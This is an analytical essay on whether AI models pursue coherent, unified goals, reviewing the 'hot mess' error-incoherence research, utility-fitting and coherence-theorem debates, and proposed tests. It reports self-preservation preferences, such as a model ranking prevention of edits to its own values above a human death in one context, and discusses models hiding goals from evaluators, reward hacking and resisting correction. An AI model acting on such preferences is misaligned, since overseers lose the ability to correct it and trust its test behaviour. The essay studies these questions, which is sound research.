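Coherence can also describe how an agent acts during a task. In this sense, an agent is coherent if its actions make sense as the pursuit of one goal, even if nobody has asked it to rank outcomes. A coding agent might rank outcomes consistently when asked, yet fix a bug in one attempt and break an unrelated part of the program in the next.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, pointed out that a common argument about AI risk assumes a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this, because people seem to be the most intelligent animals and yet often undermine their own goals. He conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

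To test it, he surveyed 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked these entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence (one person both wrote a list and ranked). The coherence question asked, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the second.

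The raters agreed closely about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. In an online discussion of his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, commenters suggested that raters had mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree won't learn to pull a lever for water, but its behaviour is easy to describe, so it may seem more coherent than a rat.

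The pattern among organisations could come from how people chose the list. An organisation can become well known by being intelligent or by being coherent. Among well-known organisations, the less coherent ones will therefore tend to be more intelligent, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

Another commenter argued that an agent doesn't need to be coherent to be dangerous. People kill amoebas with bleach, although an amoeba's behaviour may fit a single goal better than a person's does. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something similar, suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent is still five times as effective.

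### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the research began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, so it captures mistakes that the model makes consistently. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

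error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task 30 times, and its program passes a unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code) in 24 of them. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average outcome is 0.8 and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8.

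For a single pass-or-fail test, this score always equals the pass rate. An agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to 80% goes from 0.2 to 0.8, and its errors look less coherent because it has become better at the task. Over many tests, the researchers add up the variances and the errors before dividing, so tests that the agent always fails lower the score and tests that it always passes have no effect.

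The table shows the same difficulty with invented figures for a small and a large model.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Large model, averaging 10 answers | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The large model's answers vary half as much as the small one's, and its total error is less than a third as large. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to measure the kind of errors a model makes rather than how often it makes them, so a rise in the ratio doesn't show that a model has become more erratic.

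### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They used four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, the general knowledge exam, with 100 questions from each subject.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software and unit tests check the result.
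- Safety questions about matters such as whether the model would accept a change to its training objectives.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples, and collected three answers to each prompt. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as randomness.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups and measured error-incoherence in each. Error-incoherence rose with length on GPQA and SWE-bench for every model family. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence on GPQA and the rate at which it rose with length were nearly identical at every size, although the larger models got more questions right.

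The evidence from the safety questions is weaker because the researchers show only the sets of multiple-choice questions that had a noticeable trend. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. Questions in this form have no single correct reply, so the researchers used a text encoder to turn each reply into numbers and measured only the variance, which mostly rose with the length of the reasoning.

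Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole trend. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this could still be a property of the questions. A short chain of reasoning might lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. A model might also write more because it is undecided, in which case long reasoning would be a symptom of inconsistency and not its cause.

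The effect of reasoning budgets fits this second explanation. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused inconsistent errors, error-incoherence should have risen. Reasoning also made most models' preferences more orderly in the ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues.

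Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, as in the last row of the table. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average ten attempts at an action it can't undo, such as issuing a refund.

### What changes with size

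Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the 32B model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on the easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell about as fast as in the other groups but variance fell much more slowly, so error-incoherence stayed flat or rose. The researchers call this last trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 models gave similar results on MMLU, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions.

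Part of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may reflect progress. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an error-incoherence of about 0. If a larger model gets that question right half the time and otherwise repeats the old mistake, its score is about 0.5. Grouping questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them could also exaggerate the trend, because that model probably reasoned longest about the questions it answered least consistently. This effect may be small, since models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions.

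The clearest rise with size came from a much simpler experiment. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network that language models use, to imitate an optimiser. This is a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, in this case

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and A is a matrix that makes the slope much steeper in some directions than in others. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, one digit at a time.

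After training, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias here is the distance between the average endpoint and the target, and variance is the scatter of the endpoints. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much more than variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic who posts as RobertM objects that the small transformers had high bias because they lacked the ability to follow the path to the target, not because they had learned a different target. The training data also contained only one objective, so the experiment couldn't show how readily a model would learn a wrong one.

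RobertM also argues that the paper's abstract stressed the results that supported its thesis, even though errors became more consistent with size, or stayed about the same, in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. A co-author replied in the discussion of the post that error-incoherence rises robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two are Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which had 11 raters, and the small transformers. Only the third setting measures language models, and its results are mixed. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

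*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also found no steady improvement in consistency with size, this time in newer models. The study tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², so five successes or five failures score 1, and four successes score 0.36. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a problem.

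This score can also fall when a model improves. If a model goes from no successes to three out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04. On harder GAIA tasks, some models became less consistent and others became more consistent, so the study doesn't fully support a link between difficulty and inconsistency.

*ResearchGym* (2026) likens its results to those of Hägele and colleagues because an agent given real AI research problems beat the existing methods on the main task in only 1 of 15 runs. This shows that the agent was unreliable, but not whether its 14 failures were similar to one another.

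### Do benchmark errors say anything about a model's goals?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They reason that a capable system with the wrong goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would appear as bias. One commenter gave the example of a game-playing agent that learned to move right instead of going for a coin.

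However, most errors on these benchmarks have little to do with goals. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times, it probably has a gap in its knowledge. This repeated error is a real bias, but it doesn't show that the model is aiming at anything other than the right answer. A fall in this bias shows that the model has learned some chemistry, but doesn't show what it would do with more power.

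A model that hid its goals would be even harder to detect this way. Once it acted on its goal, it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, which is why one of the authors wrote that such a model "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures". But if it behaved well whenever researchers tested it, as RobertM points out, they would measure no such bias, and its few honest mistakes could be quite inconsistent.

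RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be above 0.99, but he sees no reason to rule out that it would coherently pursue goals against his interests. The author replied that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time. This reassurance depends on whether the tests would have revealed the goal.

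The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. The author expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in error have often held from toy systems up to intelligent models. That is a reason to take the measurements seriously, but only for predicting the same kind of error on similar tasks. A defender of the paper in the same discussion called it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

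A coherent agent can still act differently from one attempt to the next. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and another commenter noted that players who do this would count as highly incoherent by the paper's measure, however well they played. An agent could also pursue a different wrong aim in each attempt but stick to it throughout. Its errors would then vary widely between attempts, although each attempt would be coherent. The authors acknowledge that they didn't study whether errors within a single attempt are related. One of them said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

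The safety questions come closest to being about goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. The switching suggests that Sonnet 4 had no settled answer to that question, but an answer about disconnection is only a stated preference.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors need different remedies depending on their cause. An agent might lose track of an instruction during a long task, never look for a danger it could have discovered, or weigh its values badly. The post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the agent decides, to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results. Some of these failures could also be consistent, since an agent that never checks for a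 danger will make the same mistake every time, which would count as bias.

Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to cases where developers reward the right behaviour, and they believe their tasks met this condition. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and consistent error should eventually make up most of its total error. They therefore think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

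### How rankings can improve while errors become less consistent

Preference cycles become rarer in more capable models, but error-incoherence doesn't reliably fall. Both can be true because the cycle rate covers all of a model's choices, while error-incoherence describes only its errors. As a model improves, its remaining errors can become less consistent even as its answers overall become more consistent.

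For example, suppose two models repeatedly answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The smaller model always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong, and answers the other 20 at random. The larger model always gets 88 right, always gets 2 wrong, and answers the other 10 at random. The larger model's answers vary on half as many questions, but its error-incoherence is higher (0.36 versus 0.13) because consistent mistakes have fallen by a larger proportion than random ones.

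Preference questions have no correct answers, so they have no bias to measure. A model that answers them less randomly will form fewer cycles. On an exam, however, error-incoherence could rise even as the model's answers become less random, because its consistent mistakes might disappear faster than the randomness does.

The length of the task matters too. In most preference experiments the model answers with a single letter, while an agent may take hundreds of actions. A model could prefer a working program to a broken one every time someone asks, and still break the program by accident. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it has about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. A better model that gets 99.9% of steps right has an 82% chance. But on a task ten times as long, the better model's chance falls to about 14%, even though its preference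 for the working program hasn't changed.

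## What can these measurements show about a single, unified goal?

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a coherent ranking could lead a model to pursue goals. But a model whose choices fit one ranking almost perfectly might pursue a single goal in every task, have many separate habits that mostly agree, or have no goals at all.

Goal unification means combining a system's separate motives into one ordering that governs its choices in every context. An online post, *Is strong coherence anti natural*, describes the extreme case, in which a system always picks roughly the action that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. The post contrasts this with shard theory, which holds that a learning system acquires many separate drives, or "shards". Each reward strengthens the decision-making habit that led to it, and that habit is later most active in similar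 situations. The post argues that people and animals have values of this kind.

A model with context-bound drives might aim to pass tests while it writes code and to comfort people while it gives advice, with nothing to settle which matters more when the two conflict. A unified goal would settle such conflicts, but it could still produce different behavior in different contexts. A salesperson who wants only money, for example, may be charming to customers and ruthless with suppliers. Researchers therefore have to check whether a model ranks the same final outcomes in the same way in every context, and whether that ranking affects what it does.

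### Why a utility function is weak evidence of a goal

A utility function summarises a pattern in choices without showing what caused the pattern. For example, a program could always pick the option with the longer description. Apart from ties, its choices would be complete and transitive. A utility function that counts letters would predict every held-out choice, and swapping the order of the options would change nothing, even though the program isn't trying to bring anything about.

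Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argued in 2014 that a utility function can always be fitted to a set of pairwise choices. This holds only if we can redescribe the options, because no utility function fits a cycle among fixed options. The cycle disappears if we describe the options more finely, so that "an apple when the alternative was a pear" and "an apple when the alternative was a plum" count as different options.

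Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world, so fitting such a function can't be evidence of a goal. For example, suppose a robot only twitches. Its behaviour perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history, but nobody would call it goal-directed.

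Shah's critics mostly accept the logic but question how much follows from it. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is that a goal can give a simpler account of behavior. A chess program's moves are easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its code, whereas the robot's utility function just lists its twitches.

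Other critics reply that training would eliminate strange preferences over whole histories, because developers reward results and a system that runs in circles produces none. They may well be right, but their conclusion depends on how systems are trained and doesn't follow from coherence alone.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. A system that cares somewhat about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently would get more of what it wants by becoming consistent. This creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if coherence doesn't guarantee it. The claim is about how systems change over time, so a single measurement of a finished model can't test it.

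The dispute depends on what the utilities are assigned to. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah, since no theorem requires utilities to be assigned to states of the world rather than whole histories, though its author later lost confidence in the definitions it uses. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers only values over the final state of a simple, fully predictable world. With that restriction, some behaviour is incoherent. For example, if a robot goes to the kitchen when it could reach the garden, and to the garden when it could reach the kitchen, no strict ranking of the two places explains both trips.

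*Utility Engineering* imposes a similar restriction by fixing the list of outcomes in advance. Its utilities could have fitted the models' preferences badly, and for weak models they did, so Shah's construction doesn't make the result trivial. But the program that prefers long descriptions would also have passed the test, so a good fit doesn't show that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

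### Would a capable system need one ranking?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to have a unified goal because they think incoherent agents make worse choices. They argue that, according to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The researchers expect capable agents to avoid dominated strategies, so they conclude that capable agents will maximise expected utility.

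Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity and two conditions on lotteries. The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions, and the most careful ones for the other three axioms assume completeness.

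Thornley therefore focuses on completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her choose it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering her the album for the egg, then a slightly damaged egg for the album, leaving her with something worse than she started with. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices. An agent can therefore avoid such losses without a single ranking of everything.

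In the replies to Thornley's post, one commenter said the title was wrong because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence, and asked for a stronger case against completeness. The complaint about the title is partly a dispute over words. Thornley has shown that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, so we can't infer that an agent has a single goal just because it is capable. However, the policy that protects such an agent requires it to remember what it has turned down. A language model that starts each conversation afresh couldn't follow that policy from one conversation to the next.

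Forced choices can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because a model with either must still pick a letter. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, which improve an option step by step, could help. If a model clearly preferred the top step to the bottom one, but still chose about 50–50 between each of the seven steps and some other option, that would suggest a gap.

### What pooled choices can hide

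Separate drives can also look like one ranking when researchers pool choices from different contexts. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C in 60% of its uses and C, B, A in the other 40%, and always follows the current ranking. In the pooled data, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C 60% of the time each. The ranking A, B, C therefore predicts the majority choice for every pair, even though the model follows the opposite ranking in 40% of its uses.

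Only the size of the probabilities reveals the mixture. In Thurstone's model with equal variances of ½, a probability of 0.60 corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.253. If A is above B by this amount, and B is above C by the same amount, then A is about 0.51 above C and should beat it 69% of the time. The table compares this prediction with the pooled choices and adds a second case.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
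|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings ABC (60%) and CBA (40%), pooled | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Thurstone's model, fitted to A–B and B–C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, pooled equally | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A gap of nine percentage points is hard to detect with 20 answers per pair, because the standard error of each probability is about 11 points. Researchers would have to combine many triples. *Utility Engineering* uses a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own variance, which makes the mixture even harder to detect. If A's variance is far larger than those of B and C, the model can put all three probabilities very close to 0.60. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that a mixture of Thurstone choosers need not fit Thurstone's model, although this one nearly fits.

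Pooled human choices show a stronger version of the same pattern. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. Most chose KitKat over M&M's, and M&M's over Fruit Snacks. If everyone had shared one set of noisy preferences, those results would imply that people chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 83.9% of the time, but they did so only 61.3% of the time. A separate set of yes-or-no questions showed that people differed widely in how they felt about M&M's and Fruit Snacks, which partly explains why the pooled choices didn't fit a single set of preferences.

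The last row of the table shows the opposite error. A model ranks three outcomes A, B, C in one context, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in a third, and the three contexts are equally common. Its preferences are coherent within each context but form a cycle when pooled, just as one person's preferences can when they combine several consistent criteria. A researcher who saw only the pooled answers would wrongly report that the model had no ranking.

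Choices pooled across contexts can therefore look coherent even if the model has no single set of preferences, or form a cycle even if its preferences within each context are consistent. The problem arose in Wasson and colleagues' moral comparisons, where averaging produced rankings that most of the separate choice sets lacked. The remedy is to record the context of every choice and fit a ranking to each context separately.

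Trhlik and colleagues compared rankings from four writing tasks and from the question asked without a task, and found that they broadly agreed. This is evidence against a model having wholly different drives for news articles and Reddit posts. But much of the agreement comes from comparisons that almost any model or person would make the same way, such as preferring a saved life to a debt. A model could make these comparisons correctly in every context without having a goal that applies across them.

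### Four explanations for the trend

More capable models might look more coherent for at least four reasons. The table gives the main predictions of each.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| One evaluator is forming | Rankings grow more alike across contexts and personas, and affect behaviour even at a cost |
| Models know better what people approve of | A model's ranking matches its own forecast of public approval, and the match improves with capability |
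| Post-training produces a steadier assistant | Coherence depends on post-training, and the ranking changes when the persona does |
| Answers contain less noise | Small models' majority answers are as orderly as large ones' once researchers repeat each question enough |

More than one of these could be true. For example, a steadier assistant would also give less noisy answers, and developers train the assistant to say things people approve of.

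Less noise probably explains part of the increase in coherence with scale, but noise can't explain all the inconsistency that remains in the strongest models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) sampled models' answers repeatedly and measured how many different positions they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, and gave the same position every time on 71% to 94% of questions. The measure is designed to catch only obvious inconsistencies. Still, if these models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, large changes between contexts or personas are unlikely to be random.

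The same study found much less consistency in models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code. So training can reduce consistency without changing a model's size. The two least consistent of these models also lost 16 and 20 points on a maths test, so part of the drop in consistency may reflect general damage to the models.

Knowledge of public approval would explain why capable models' rankings resemble one another, since most people agree that a cure for a disease is better than a kayak. This explanation also fits Mazeika and colleagues' findings about power. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated the scores with the models' utilities. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, with exceptions. Models' liking for non-coercive power was moderate and showed no trend with capability. If one goal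 were forming, we might expect both kinds of power to become more attractive to more capable models, because power is useful for almost any goal.

But some preferences are hard to explain as predictions of what the public would endorse. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. It might be imitating selfish AIs from fiction, or the estimated exchange rates might be unreliable. Researchers could test the approval explanation directly by asking each model what most people would choose and checking whether its own choices differ from that prediction.

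Preferences change a lot between personas, which fits the explanation based on a steadier assistant. Gilg and colleagues found that personas partly share an internal direction that marks attractive tasks, but they found no clear ranking common to all personas. Developers can also train coherent decision-making directly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) fine-tuned six Gemma and Qwen models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, to make decisions that follow from given utilities. Errors fell for all six models, and fell nearly as much in subject areas that the training had left out. The largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the utilities on fewer than 2% of items with familiar wording when they reasoned in writing. It seems that a model can learn to apply a utility function correctly, and doing so doesn't require a goal of its own.

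The single-evaluator explanation makes the strongest predictions and has the least support so far. For example, it predicts that models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, but Zhou and Ackerman did not find this.

### Do models protect their own preferences?

People who worry about unified goals often worry most about goal-guarding, in which a system resists changes to its goals. If a system's goal is to prevent asteroid strikes and developers remove that goal, more asteroids may strike, so the change is bad by the system's present standards.

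Mazeika and colleagues looked for this attitude with what they call a corrigibility score. They take two outcomes, say a cure for a disease with a utility of 2 and a kayak with a utility of 0.5, and describe a future in which the model prefers the kayak. The severity of this reversal is the difference between the two utilities, here 1.5. They add many such reversals to the list of outcomes and estimate the model's utility for each one. The score is the correlation between the reversals' severity and their utility.

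Suppose a model gives utilities of 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1 to reversals with severities of 1.5, 2.5 and 4. Its utilities fall as severity rises, so its score is close to −1. A model whose utilities didn't depend on severity would score about 0. Mazeika and colleagues report that the score falls as models get larger, so larger models more strongly disfavor big changes in their preferences. They add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

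Noise could produce some of the fall. Random answers pull any correlation towards 0, so if every model had an equally strong preference against severe reversals, the least noisy models would have the most negative scores. But noise couldn't explain a fall from a clearly positive score to a negative one.

A bigger problem is that the reversals sound bad for everyone. A model could dislike a future in which an AI prefers asteroid strikes to medical cures for that reason alone, without being attached to its own preferences. To separate these explanations, researchers could describe the same reversal in a different AI or in a person. They could also train a model to have an unpopular preference and then offer to correct that preference. A model that is attached to its preferences should oppose the correction, while one that follows public approval should welcome it.

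Trhlik and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. Preventing self-modification here apparently means that the model stops an edit to its own values. It gave the same ranking for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

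In the school essay, the outcomes about human lives may have dropped in rank more than the self-modification outcome rose, so the essay may not have made Claude more protective of itself. On average, outcomes about human lives moved by 2.9 places between contexts, while those about Claude itself moved by only 1.3. Trhlik and colleagues also picked this comparison to illustrate the effect of context, and it may reflect only Claude's guess about what a school essay should argue.

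If the preference is real, it isn't the consistent ranking that a unified goal would produce. But a drive that is active in only some contexts can still cause behavior that protects it in those contexts. For example, a smoker who sincerely wants to quit on Monday morning may hide a packet from her family during a craving that night. The craving only has to control what she does while she has the chance to hide the packet.

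It matters which context activates a model's drive. A drive that appeared only in school essays would have few chances to interfere with training, but one that appeared whenever the model was under evaluation, or had access to its own training code, could do serious harm even if it were absent everywhere else. The model would be less able to carry out a long plan based on that drive, though, since different drives would guide it in other contexts and might lead it to undo its earlier work.

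Conversely, a model could have a unified goal and not guard it, if that goal were to do what its developers want, including accepting their changes. Incomplete preferences might also keep a model from resisting shutdown, because a model with a preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on would have no reason to give anything up to carry on. Having a unified goal and guarding it are therefore separate properties, and researchers need to measure both.

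### What did training select?

Comparing finished models can't show when a ranking formed or what kind of training produced it. For that, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide some of the closest evidence in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They fit utilities to 500 items and measure decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, multiplied by 100, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. A model that chose its preferred item 80% of the time in every pair would score 60, and one that chose at random would score about 0.

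Two versions of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, start from the same checkpoint and have the same number of parameters. The version trained to follow instructions scored 61.3, and the version trained to reason at length scored 33.2. Size can't explain the difference, so post-training seems to matter a great deal. However, the reasoning version also did worse on questions about whether well-known things exist, and Nutter and colleagues suspect that its chat format interferes with their tests. Part of the gap may come from this interference.

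Alibaba's released version of Qwen3-14B scored 65.3. The researchers also trained the pretrained model on some extra general text, then gave it a much lighter post-training than Alibaba's, with 200,000 examples. That version scored 18. The two versions are the same size, so size can't explain the difference in coherence. Capability still could, since the researchers' version was also far less capable.

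Another of their experiments partly separates decisiveness from capability. They trained finished models on invented documents designed to install a hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare. Decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4 in Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 in Llama 3.3 70B, while average scores on capability tests fell by only about six points. When they instead trained the pretrained model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model, decisiveness fell less, to 44.5 and 73.3 respectively. They suggest that training a finished model on documents disrupts what post-training had built.

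These results favour the explanation based on a steadier assistant over any in which size alone produces coherence. But decisiveness is calculated from fitted utilities, so it can't directly show cycles in a model's preferences. A model with strong preferences in every context would also score highly, even if those preferences conflicted between contexts.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) shows what a fuller study could look like. It tracks sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's pressure, across 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded which questions the model gave in on and correlated that pattern with the fully pretrained model's. The correlation stayed at or below 0.15 through the second stage of pretraining, then reached 0.65 during the third, so the pattern at the end of pretraining formed mainly in the third stage.

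Researchers could track preferences during training by fitting a separate ranking for each context at every checkpoint. If one goal were forming, the rankings from different contexts should converge. If training were only making each drive steadier, each ranking would fit better without becoming more like the others.

### Tests that could tell the difference

Choices are more informative when a model must give something up to make them. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off between earning points and a competing concern, whose intensity rose in steps from 0 to 10. Intensity significantly affected choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off, far more than chance would produce. The estimated switching point, where a model gives up the points, fell within the tested range in only 15 of these. The highest estimate was 68.83, so in practice that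 model never switched.

Repeating such a test in several contexts would show whether a model gives up the same number of points in each. If it gives up 10 points to avoid harming an animal when it is writing code, but only 2 when it is planning a menu, then either the context changes the value of the points or the two choices come from different drives. If the points meant the same thing in both contexts, the second explanation would remain.

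An even better test would require a model to give something up in one context for a benefit in another. For example, researchers could let a coding agent spend some of its limited time on a note that would influence a news article another copy of the model will write tomorrow. A drive that is active only while the model writes news wouldn't affect the coding agent, so it wouldn't lead the agent to write the note. A unified goal would give the agent a reason to write it whenever the benefit was large enough. The test should also include trades that the public would disapprove of and trades under different personas, because a helpful assistant might write the note simply to be helpful.

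If no model ever gave anything up to leave the note, that wouldn't prove that the models' drives were separate, since they might not have noticed the opportunity or believed that the note would have any effect. Researchers would first have to show that a model takes the opportunity when a user instructs it to. If the model then ignored the opportunity whenever taking it would serve only its own ranking, the most natural conclusion would be that the ranking doesn't extend beyond the context in which researchers measured it.
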